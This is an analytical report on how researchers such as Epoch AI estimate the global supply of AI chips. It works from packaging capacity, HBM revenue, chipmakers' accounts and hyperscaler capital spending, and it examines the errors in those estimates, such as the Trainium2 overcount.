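Intel's EMIB-T process is closer to a substitute for CoWoS. It connects dies and memory through small bridges inside the package's base instead of a full interposer, and it suits the custom AI chips that Google and Amazon design. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports that Taiwanese analysts put its capacity at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers per month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. Converting the capacity into CoWoS wafers adds another assumption to an already uncertain forecast.

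Even an exact wafer count wouldn't give the number of chips, because packages are getting bigger. TSMC's largest CoWoS package in mass production covers 5.5 reticles (a reticle is the largest area that a chipmaking machine can expose in one shot), and the company plans a 14-reticle version with up to 20 HBM stacks for 2028. The larger package takes up about 2.5 times the area, so a wafer holds at most about 40% as many. In the extreme case, if every package grew that much while capacity doubled from 130,000 to 260,000 wafers, TSMC would finish about a fifth fewer packages. Each would be far more powerful, so using the wafer forecasts in a model requires package sizes by chip type.

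### Estimating the HBM market

Epoch AI estimates the world's HBM supply from one maker at a time:

HBM market = the maker's HBM revenue ÷ its share of the HBM market

For SK Hynix, Epoch AI first has to calculate HBM revenue by multiplying the company's DRAM revenue by HBM's share of it. SK Hynix said that share was about 30% in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron has reported its HBM revenue more directly, saying that it was over $1 billion a quarter in early 2025, grew by nearly 50% in the following quarter, and was "nearly $2 billion" in the quarter after that. The market shares come from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm.

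Epoch AI's quarterly results add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025, close to Micron's figures of $18 billion and $35 billion for the world market. The match gives only limited support to Epoch AI's results, because Epoch AI chose which company's data to use in each quarter and checked the results against those same totals. Micron's $35 billion also includes an estimate of its two competitors' sales, so it isn't an anchor disclosure like Micron's own revenue. Goldman Sachs's figure of $36 billion for 2025 adds a little support, though its analysts also hear what Micron tells investors.

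Epoch AI estimates that the quarterly market rose from $2.5 billion to $7.5 billion during 2024, then dropped to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, after Chinese buyers had stockpiled HBM ahead of American export controls. Dividing the 2024 total evenly would hide both changes, because it would give $4.5 billion for every quarter.

Micron's small market share makes it a poor base for the calculation. Epoch AI's estimate of $9.5 billion for the third quarter of 2025 implies a 21% share for Micron if its revenue was $2 billion. The table shows the results for other shares.

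| Micron's assumed share | Implied HBM market | Difference from $9.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | $11.1 billion | +17% |
| 21% | $9.5 billion | None |
| 22% | $9.1 billion | −4% |
| 24% | $8.3 billion | −12% |
| 25.7% | $7.8 billion | −18% |

An error of three percentage points in the company's market share changes the estimated size of the market by 12% to 17%. For a company with half the market, the same error would change the estimate by only about 6%.

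The 22% and 25.7% rows reflect an ambiguity. Micron said in its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that its HBM share was on track to match its overall DRAM share in the third calendar quarter. TrendForce later put that DRAM share at 25.7%, up from 22% in the previous quarter, according to ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 3분기 연속 D램 점유율 1위 수성*. Taken literally, Micron's statement implies an HBM market of $7.8 billion.

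SK Hynix's sales suggest that this is too low. The company had DRAM revenue of $13.75 billion in the quarter, so if HBM was still 40% of that, it sold $5.5 billion of HBM. Since Micron sold another $2 billion, a market of $7.8 billion would leave Samsung with only $300 million, which is hard to believe for one of three makers. A market of $9.5 billion would leave it with $2 billion. Micron made its statement in September 2025, before the quarter had ended, and may have had the earlier 22% in mind.

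The dates don't quite match either, because Micron's fiscal quarter ran from June to August, a month earlier than the calendar quarter. Its HBM revenue was growing by about a third per quarter, so a month's difference could change the revenue figure by around 10%, about the same effect as a two-point error in the share.

### What the memory makers' 2026 figures add

In December 2025, Micron predicted in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that the HBM market would reach about $100 billion in 2028, two years earlier than it had previously expected. It had also agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. By the end of September 2026, it had contracts for most of its 2027 supply, according to 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*. These statements show that HBM is scarce, but they don't include the quantity available.

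Micron's revenue figures by business unit don't list HBM separately. The cloud memory unit, under which Micron discusses HBM, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the quarter to August 2026, up from $4.5 billion a year earlier. HBM made up a little under half of the earlier figure, but applying that fraction to the later one would be a mistake, because ordinary DRAM prices rose so much in between.

That price rise also makes the method unusable for SK Hynix. World DRAM revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data in Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*, compared with $41.4 billion a year before. Counterpoint gave SK Hynix 29% of the market (The Korea Times, *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3*, 2026), which is about $56 billion. If HBM were still 40% of the company's DRAM revenue, SK Hynix alone would be selling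 $22 billion of it per quarter, or close to $90 billion a year, nearly as much as Micron expects from the entire market in 2028. An estimate for 2026 needs a new figure from SK Hynix for the percentage of its DRAM revenue that comes from HBM.

DRAM shares are no longer a safe stand-in for HBM shares either. Counterpoint put Micron's DRAM share at 25% in the second quarter of 2026 and 21% in the third. In March, S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected Micron's HBM revenue to be roughly $3.7 billion in the quarter from March to May. Dividing that revenue by 25% gives a world HBM market of $14.8 billion, while using 21% gives $17.6 billion. The two estimates differ only because Micron's share of all DRAM changed, which may have had nothing to do with HBM.

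Measuring HBM in dollars is also a problem because prices and quantities have moved in opposite directions. Counterpoint analysts quoted in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) said HBM prices fell in the year to the second quarter of 2026. They attributed the fall to cheaper HBM3E, the generation used in Blackwell chips, and delays to its successor, HBM4. If the average price fell by 10%, the same revenue would pay for 11% more memory. Micron expects HBM prices to rise substantially in 2027, so revenue could then grow faster than the supply of memory for AI chips.

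Ordinary DRAM also competes with HBM for factory space. Micron says that making a given amount of HBM takes as much capacity as making about three times that amount of DDR5, the standard memory for servers and PCs, and that the ratio will grow with later generations. When DDR5 prices surge, a memory maker can earn more by making less HBM, unless contracts commit it to supplying HBM or HBM buyers pay more. Models of HBM supply should therefore include the makers' total DRAM capacity and the price gap between the two products instead of treating supply as fixed.

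## Chip sales inferred from company accounts

Wafer, packaging and memory figures show roughly how many AI chips the industry could have made. For the number it sold, researchers turn to the sellers' accounts. The calculation has only two inputs:

chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price of that model

Companies rarely publish either one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset of AI chip sales explains how it estimates both for Nvidia and AMD. Google and Amazon mostly keep their chips for their own data centers, so Epoch AI has to find other evidence for those chips.

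### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia divides the revenue of its Data Center division into compute and networking.

| Nvidia fiscal period | Data Center revenue | Compute only |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 – January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| February 2023 – January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 – January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
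| February – October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Epoch AI uses Nvidia's compute revenue and excludes networking revenue, which comes from the cables and switches that connect chips. Nvidia gave no split for the first year, so the 75% compute share for that year is an assumption. Compute revenue also includes some software and rented cloud capacity, which Epoch AI estimates at 1% to 5%.

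The next step is to divide the revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives often give figures on earnings calls. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. The H20 for China brought in $4.6 billion, or about 13%. Total compute revenue was therefore around $35 billion, which leaves $5.9 billion for the H100 and H200.

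Dividing by Epoch AI's price ranges gives the chip counts below. The central count uses the geometric mean of each range.

| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Range of chips | Central count | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $24.5 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 583,000–742,000 | 658,000 | 1,660,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 354,000–460,000 | 404,000 | 60,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.9 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 197,000–268,000 | 230,000 | 230,000 |

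The H20 accounts for almost a third of the chips and 3% of the computing power. An error in the revenue split can therefore raise one total while lowering the other. Moving $1 billion of revenue from the H20 to Blackwell would lower the chip total by about 61,000 and raise the computing power total by about 55,000 H100e.

Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes that sales ran at a constant rate within each one. In the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell revenue was $11 billion. After taking off 3% for software and cloud services, that comes to about 287,000 chips. Since 65 of the quarter's 91 days were in 2024, about 205,000 of those chips fall in the last calendar quarter of 2024, close to the 201,000 in Epoch AI's January 2026 data. But Blackwell had only just started shipping, so deliveries were probably heavier in January than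 in November, and the method probably assigns too many chips to 2024.

Price is the least certain input. Jensen Huang said in March 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Analysts put the price of a full rack of 72 chips at $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but part of that pays for networking and for components that Nvidia doesn't sell. Epoch AI chose $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range by what it calls a "somewhat unprincipled" amount. It also estimated the price from production cost. A B200, the first main Blackwell model, costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $26,000 to $32,000 at a gross margin of 75% to 80%. Epoch AI gave this estimate less weight because it doesn't know Nvidia's margin on that chip.

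### Nvidia's own count

Huang disclosed in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October of that year, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check Epoch AI's model. The model's estimates were 4.3 million for Hopper, 7.5% too high, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, 15% too low. The two errors nearly cancel in the total.

Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he counted dies. A reader who missed the small print would credit Blackwell with about 15 million H100e instead of 7.6 million. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of about 13 million for everything Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Treating the 6 million as chips is also inconsistent with Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI's model implies roughly $100 billion of Blackwell sales, which would put the price below $17,000 per chip, about half of what customers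 were paying.

Rounding could explain the Hopper difference but probably not the Blackwell one. Epoch AI's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million, not 6 million.

Some Blackwell revenue may have been counted as Hopper revenue. Reassigning the roughly $9 billion attributed to the 300,000 surplus Hopper chips would account for some 225,000 Blackwell chips, or half of the shortfall. Lower Blackwell prices would have to explain the rest. If lower prices explained the whole shortfall, the average Blackwell chip would have sold for about $33,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the earlier models and well below its range of $38,000 to $49,000 for the newer B300. Cheaper variants, such as the B100 and chips sold outside full racks, could have pulled the average down. A combination of misclassified revenue and lower prices seems more likely than either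 alone.

Another remark by Nvidia also suggests that the Blackwell count is too low. Nvidia said that by April 2025 the largest cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 of the 72-chip racks a week. Thirteen weeks at that rate would be about 940,000 chips, while Epoch AI's January data shows 650,000 for the second quarter. However, the weekly figure may be above average, since companies are more likely to quote a good week than a typical one.

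The same data suggests that Epoch AI's 90% intervals for Blackwell were too narrow. The upper ends of its quarterly intervals add up to 2.97 million, slightly less than Nvidia's figure. Adding upper ends usually exaggerates the uncertainty because errors in different quarters partly cancel, but these errors wouldn't cancel much because they come largely from one price assumption. Huang's number may be rounded up from as little as 2.75 million, which would fall inside the range, although executives of listed companies tend to round sales down.

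The Hopper result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the estimate was partly fitted to Nvidia's disclosed figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team found a bug that had made its 2024 and 2025 prices too high. Fixing the bug pushed the estimated number of Hopper chips above Nvidia's figure, so the team raised its price assumptions until the total was almost back to its earlier value. This was a sensible use of an anchor disclosure, but it made the estimate less independent of Nvidia's figure.

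The figures for Hopper revenue also disagree. Huang said that the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's accounts gives Hopper $126 billion, enough for about 5 million chips at that price. Some of the extra money may have come from complete servers, or from the L40, a lower-grade data center chip whose sales Epoch AI counts as zero. One analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, so the L40 can't account for much of the gap.

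### Google's chips in Broadcom's accounts

Google designs its TPUs (tensor processing units) but buys them from Broadcom, an American chip company that does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes the number of chips. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue, which was about $20 billion in fiscal 2025. Broadcom's executives said custom AI chips were around 65% of this, or $13 billion, and networking was the rest. Epoch AI assumes about 90% of the custom-chip revenue came from Google, which gives roughly $12 billion.

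Google's share was easier to work out for 2024. Broadcom's other large custom-chip customer was Meta, which had to disclose that it paid Broadcom $987 million because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that payment left $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. The 90% share for 2025 is an extrapolation, though growth in Google's capital spending and other analysts' estimates lead to similar amounts.

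TPUs had no market price when Google was the only buyer, so Epoch AI builds one from a bill of materials, an itemised estimate of what the processor die, memory, packaging and other parts cost. It then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v7, also called Ironwood, costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make. If a chip costs $5,000, a 50% margin implies a price of $10,000, so each $1 billion of revenue would represent 100,000 chips. A 65% margin implies a price of about $14,300, so the same revenue would represent 70,000 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate of the margin is 60%. The bank UBS estimated 55%, and Tan told investors in early 2026 that 45% to 50% was too low, though he had an interest in reassuring them.

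Epoch AI's resulting prices agree well with those of an outside research firm for three older TPUs. For the v7, the firm's price was $8,000 and Epoch AI's was $12,000. At the lower price, the same revenue would pay for 50% more chips. Two other reports give prices of $12,000 and $13,000, which support Epoch AI's figure.

An accurate chip count can still give a wrong estimate of computing power if the assumed mix of chip generations is wrong. Epoch AI learned from experts that Google's suppliers switch quickly from one TPU generation to the next, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. In January 2026, it revised its estimate of the TPU production mix and made small changes to margins. These revisions raised its TPU count by only 5% but its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

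Broadcom's AI revenue has since become harder to break down by customer and chip. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Tan forecast $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for a single quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025. He said that Broadcom was increasing shipments of TPUs for Google, Ironwood chips for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, so it would no longer be safe to assume that Google accounts for 90%. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that production shipments of a newer TPU, the 8i, began in the same quarter, so the mix of chips is also changing.

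TPUs sold directly to customers have a different price from the one Google pays. Anthropic has committed to over a million TPUs, and SemiAnalysis estimates that it is buying about 400,000 of them outright and renting the rest through Google's cloud. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* values those 400,000 Ironwood chips at $10 billion in finished racks. That is $25,000 per chip, twice what Epoch AI thinks Google pays, because a rack contains much more than TPUs. Dividing rack revenue by the bare-chip price would therefore give about twice the actual number of chips.

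Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more chips than in the second quarter, which implies second-quarter shipments of around 485,000. A projection in The Next Web of 4.3 million TPUs for the whole year would therefore require about 3 million in the first and fourth quarters combined. At least one of the figures must be well off, unless TPUs supplied by another company or a different way of counting explain part of the difference.

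### AMD's combined segment

AMD's reported data center revenue combines its Instinct AI chips with EPYC server processors. AMD has said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and that quarterly revenue from the MI300 chips in that family first passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Working from these two statements, Epoch AI fills in the other quarters so that Instinct's share of data center revenue rises from about 30% at the start of 2024 to 47% at the end.

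Epoch AI has less information for 2025. For the third quarter, it assumes that Instinct chips brought in 40% to 53% of the $4.34 billion in revenue from AMD's data center segment, or about $2 billion. AMD was selling both old and new models, at prices from roughly $10,000 to $30,000. That $2 billion would have bought 160,000 chips if all were older MI300Xs at $12,500 each, or 73,000 if all were new MI355Xs at $27,500. Epoch AI's January estimate, which assumes a mix of models, was 114,000.

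One large contract allows a partial check of these estimates. El Capitan, an American government supercomputer, uses 44,500 MI300A chips, and AMD delivered most of them in the second and third quarters of 2024. Epoch AI's January data lists sales of 54,000 MI300As for those two quarters, which is plausible if AMD had other buyers. But it also lists 52,000 for the fourth quarter, which looks too high because sales of the chip had slowed by then, according to Epoch AI's methodology.

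None of this changes the world total much, because AMD's chips in the third quarter of 2025 came to about 200,000 H100e, compared with 2.4 million for Nvidia.

### How the Trainium2 estimate went wrong

Amazon's Trainium2 was the hardest chip to estimate, because Amazon neither sells it nor reports the revenue from renting it out. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million chips, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. The estimate relied mainly on Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI has since revised its count of the chips at Rainier's two largest campuses, so the error in that count can be separated from the error in the rest of the estimate.

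| | First estimate | Revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,000,000 | 714,000 |
| Canton/Madison, Mississippi | About 300,000 | 320,000 |
| Both campuses | 1,300,000 | 1,034,000 |
| Their share of all Trainium2 chips | 52% | 74% |
| All Trainium2 chips | 2,500,000 | 1,400,000 |

The first estimate of the total number of Trainium2 chips was 1.8 times the real number because of two errors. The smaller error was a chip count for the two campuses that was 26% too high. The larger was the assumption that these campuses held about half of the world's Trainium2 chips, when the real share was closer to three-quarters.

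The error at New Carlisle came from relying on Amazon's schedule. Amazon had confirmed nearly 500,000 chips there in October 2025 and planned to reach a million by the end of the year. You et al. treated the planned million as support for their own projection. They acknowledged that they couldn't confirm the chips were running, but thought Amazon had very likely at least acquired them.

The assumed share was mostly guesswork, and some evidence already suggested it was too low. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 had grown 150% in the quarter after Rainier opened. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity before the two campuses was only about 15% of what it had at the end of 2025. An estimate by the research firm Omdia that Amazon had deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024 was evidence against this, but it mixed Trainium2 with much weaker chips. You et al.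 counted about 500,000 of the 1.3 million as Trainium2, and Epoch AI now thinks the figure was nearer 300,000.

The stated confidence was also wrong. The original range of 2 to 3 million didn't include the true value, and Epoch AI wrote in a note in the January 2026 dataset that it was "relatively confident" shipments had exceeded 2 million. Its later version of the Rainier calculation gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's number is near the bottom of that interval, and Epoch AI had seen the number by then.

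Rainier remains good evidence for a minimum, because Amazon can't have fewer Trainium2 chips than the two campuses hold. Estimating the total also requires knowing how many chips Amazon keeps elsewhere, which satellite images of the two campuses can't show.

Amazon said in February 2026 that over 1.4 million chips had "landed", which could mean either delivered or operating. The number probably described early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI suggests an uncertainty of about 10%.

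### The world total and its growth

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the first published total on 8 January 2026. The current figure is about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Most of that can be rebuilt from the detailed data that Epoch AI released later in January. The medians in that data add up to about 18 million, from which the Trainium2 correction removes 0.7 million. The data stopped in late October for Nvidia and early November for Google, and adding the missing weeks at the third quarter's rate, about 2.2 million, brings the total to about 19.5 million.

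The January data has a lower and upper bound for nearly every entry except Amazon's. The lower bounds add up to a total 19% below the median, and the upper bounds to one 23% above it. Applying these percentages to 20 million gives a range of about 16 to 25 million. This range is probably wider than a true 90% interval, because errors at different companies should partly cancel. But it doesn't account for wrong assumptions like the one that doubled the Trainium2 count.

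TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) puts the market for AI processors and accelerators at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while the chips in Epoch AI's January data for that quarter cost about $51 billion. The gap is modest, and TechInsights seems to include some central processors, which would explain part of it. The comparison supports Epoch AI's revenue figures but is only weak evidence for its chip counts. If Epoch AI had set Nvidia's prices 20% too high, it would have counted too few chips, but multiplying those chips by the same prices would still have given the right revenue.

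Estimates of growth depend on the starting year. In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found that they grew 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months (six to eight). Its older estimate, for Nvidia alone since 2019, was 2.3-fold a year.

By October 2026, the estimated growth rate since 2024 was about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. This is below the range estimated in January, but the January trend included 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia hadn't yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

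Sales in 2025 were about 13 million H100e. If they grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the cumulative total will be a little over 50 million by the end of that year. A forecaster could use this as a starting point, but it is an extrapolation, and most of the accounts needed to check it will appear only in early 2027.

### Chips outside the count

The total covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Much of the evidence for the two Chinese companies comes from outside analysts. The total leaves out chips from Meta, Intel, Microsoft (Maia) and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks that all other AI chips make up less than 10% of the world's computing power. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Intel predicted sales of 200,000 to 250,000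 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each with specifications about equal to an H100's. It later wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory and seems to have stopped reporting Gaudi revenue.

The 10% limit rests partly on a judgement that a chip designer as large as AMD couldn't have gone unnoticed. It covers only today's stock, and could soon be out of date if Broadcom's new customers buy on a scale similar to Google's.

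Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* omits some chips from the companies it covers. It leaves out Amazon's Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, because Epoch AI found too little evidence of volumes. Morgan Stanley had forecast about 180,000 chips for that year. The dataset also leaves out Nvidia's gaming and workstation chips, although some people use them for AI. Its total includes retired chips, so the figures for old models such as the A100 show how many were sold rather than how many still work.

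## Hyperscaler disclosures and the question of who owns and uses the chips

Sales estimates give a total but don't identify the buyers. Most AI chips go to hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, and the largest hyperscalers are listed in the United States. Auditors check their annual accounts, but the figures are in dollars and cover the whole company. Converting them into chips or gigawatts requires assumptions that no auditor has checked.

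### What the filings contain

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $51.4 billion in the quarter to September 2026 (Gerut, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026). Microsoft spent $45.2 billion. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said about three-quarters of that went on "short-lived assets" (The Straits Times, *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business*, 2026). This share is a useful guide to Microsoft's spending on equipment, but it includes ordinary cloud servers and storage as well as AI chips.

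Martin (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* that Microsoft's capex rose about 30% from the year before. Over the same period, its spending on property and equipment nearly doubled, to $39 billion. Capex grew more slowly mainly because it also includes some leases, and Microsoft seems to have added fewer of those.

Whether a rented data center counts towards capex depends on the type of lease. "Finance leases are included in capital expenditures, while operating leases are not," Hood told investors in July 2026, according to CFO Dive. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's remaining useful life is normally a finance lease, and companies often set the threshold at 75%. Microsoft has lengthened the assumed life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease on a new building therefore covers 60% of its assumed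 life instead of all of it, so the lease can be classified as an operating lease and excluded from capex.

This change cut Microsoft's capex forecast for calendar 2026 from about $190 billion to $175 billion, although its investment plans stayed the same, according to the news site BTW Media. In October the forecast fell again, to $170 billion. The second cut probably reflects slower building, because Microsoft blamed late data centers for its lower spending, according to the Financial Times' *Microsoft blames data centre delays for lower capital expenditure* (2026). So about three-quarters of the total $20 billion fall does not reflect a slowdown.

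Companies also disclose leases they have signed that haven't begun. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of these in June 2026, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier, and in both years they were mostly for data centers. The investment blogger techstock01 writes in *Microsoft* that the new leases begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033. Microsoft doesn't disclose the locations, the landlords, the power capacity or how much of the total begins each year.

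Purchase commitments are broader still and can include much besides computing. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's filing for the September quarter, some of them running past 2031. That is more than five times Alphabet's expected capex for 2026. Such totals are more useful as upper limits on computing purchases. At the end of 2025, Meta reported about $30 billion of non-cancelable commitments for 2026, including rented computing power, so its firm cloud contracts for that year couldn't have exceeded that amount.

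None of these lines shows how much of the money is for AI, how many chips it buys, where they go or who uses them. Capex also excludes AI chips that a company holds for sale, because accountants treat them as inventory. Google has started selling its TPUs, and IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that the company has been spending more on inventory for those sales.

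### From dollars to gigawatts

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of this, and land, buildings and utility works for the other $12 billion. The conversion is

new IT power = capex × AI share ÷ $38 billion per gigawatt

Alphabet spent about $90 billion on capex in 2025 and expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. The AI shares of 50% and 80% in the table are assumptions, because Alphabet doesn't publish the actual share. The last column shows the result if Alphabet used operating leases for all its AI buildings, so that its AI capex covered only equipment.

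| Year and AI share | AI spending | IT power at $38 billion per GW | IT power at $26 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 50% | $45 billion | 1.2 GW | 1.7 GW |
| 2025, 80% | $72 billion | 1.9 GW | 2.8 GW |
| 2026, 50% | $100 billion | 2.6 GW | 3.8 GW |
| 2026, 80% | $160 billion | 4.2 GW | 6.2 GW |

For 2025 the highest result is more than twice the lowest, and even the highest looks too low. According to Epoch AI's chip ownership estimates, Google's fleet grew from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e that year. At roughly 1,000 H100e per megawatt, the added chips need about 3.6 GW of IT power. Under the cost model, 3.6 GW would cost $137 billion, and the servers alone would cost more than Alphabet's entire capex.

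The main reason is probably that the model uses one cost per watt for every kind of chip, but Google's TPUs are much cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid $12 billion to $13 billion for TPUs in 2025, which works out at about $4,400 per H100e. A Blackwell chip costs $13,000 to $17,000 per H100e at the prices in the previous section. Google may also have bought chips before paying for the buildings to house them, or Epoch AI's TPU count may be too high.

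The model gives a more plausible result for Meta, which buys its AI chips mainly from Nvidia. Meta's fleet grew by about 1.5 million H100e in 2025. At 945 H100e per megawatt, Epoch AI's figure for a mix of Nvidia chips, that growth equals 1.6 GW, which would cost about $60 billion. Meta's total capex was $72 billion, so the implied AI share is 83%, which is high but possible. The conversion therefore seems reasonable for companies that buy mostly from Nvidia, but the estimate for Google needs a lower cost per gigawatt.

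Oracle's capex needs a different adjustment because the company leases its data centers, and it has told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex is computing equipment. It spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. If all of that went on AI, it would pay for 0.9 GW at $38 billion per gigawatt, or 1.3 GW at $26 billion.

Dividing Microsoft's $329.1 billion of future leases by the construction cost of $12 billion per GW would be a worse mistake. The result, 27 GW, would be too high because rent also pays for the landlord's financing and profit over many years.

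### Spending comes before capacity

Companies pay for land, buildings and chips before the servers run, so when spending grows quickly, even a modest delay makes a year's spending overstate the capacity added that year. For example, if a company's spending doubles every year, as Alphabet's roughly did between the September quarters of 2025 and 2026, and it pays on average six months before the capacity starts running, this year's new capacity reflects the spending rate of six months earlier. An estimate based on this year's spending would then be 41% too high.

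Debt can create the opposite problem. Epoch AI's cost model estimates the capital needed to bring a site into operation, but an owner that borrows may pay much of that amount years later. Construction delays can also postpone equipment purchases, as seems to have happened at Microsoft.

Depreciation tracks the stock of equipment in use more closely than capex does, because it normally starts when the equipment enters service. The hyperscalers don't report depreciation on AI chips separately. SpaceX did in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which reported that GPU depreciation rose by $1.673 billion in 2025. Estimating a chip count from that figure would also require the price of the chips and the period over which SpaceX writes them off.

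CoreWeave has disclosed far more. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. Dividing the extra 290 MW by the extra 197,000 chips gives 1,472 watts per GPU, very close to the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI calculated from server specifications.

For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its electrical power, which reached 850 MW. Epoch AI estimates from this figure and Nvidia's sales mix that CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100e at the end of the year, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. That interval looks too narrow. Epoch AI checked the estimate by applying the ratio of computing power to electrical power at a large OpenAI site, and got 734,000. It treats this result as agreeing with the estimate, although it falls below the interval.

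Epoch AI's figures for the chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet switched on are also inconsistent. Epoch AI adds 79,000 of these GPUs to a running fleet of about 497,000 but gives the total as 520,000, which is only 23,000 more. The 79,000 seems to include every GPU CoreWeave would install in the next quarter, not just those it had already bought.

### Landlords and tenants

Suppose a developer builds a 1 GW data center for $12 billion, and a hyperscaler leases the building and fills it with $26 billion of servers. Assume for simplicity that companies record a finance lease at the construction cost. The table shows the capacity an analyst would estimate by dividing the two companies' capex by $38 billion per gigawatt.

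| Type of lease | Tenant's capex | Landlord's capex | IT power from tenant's capex | IT power from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | $38 billion | $12 billion | 1.00 GW | 1.32 GW |
| Operating | $26 billion | $12 billion | 0.68 GW | 1.00 GW |

Adding the landlord's spending counts a building twice under a finance lease, but under an operating lease the building is missed unless that spending is included. Always excluding landlords would therefore have worked better for Microsoft before it lengthened the assumed life of its buildings than afterwards.

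Rented chips cause the same problem without any change in accounting. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and resells it to its customers. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If Microsoft resold some of CoreWeave's capacity to OpenAI, the same chips could appear in CoreWeave's 850 MW, in Microsoft's cloud and in OpenAI's 1.9 GW.

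SpaceX's data centers near Memphis held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of one data center, Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e. Adding Anthropic's capacity to the full SpaceX fleet would count those chips twice. Google then agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs starting in October, probably equal to 280,000 H100e. Without further growth, the two deals would leave SpaceX's own AI developer, SpaceXAI, with at most 840,000 H100e. Google also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, so the same company can both rent out capacity and rent it from others.

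### Assigning chips to owners

Epoch AI records chip owners and chip users in separate datasets. Its *AI Chip Owners* dataset assigns chips to the cloud company, never to the AI developer renting them. The dataset treats ownership informally, so it attributes all of Colossus 2 to SpaceXAI, although outside investors own part of the data center.

Epoch AI starts from the estimate of chips sold and assigns all Trainium chips to Amazon, all TPUs to Google, and all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group. The TPU rule worked while Google kept its chips, but Epoch AI will have to change it now that Google sells some.

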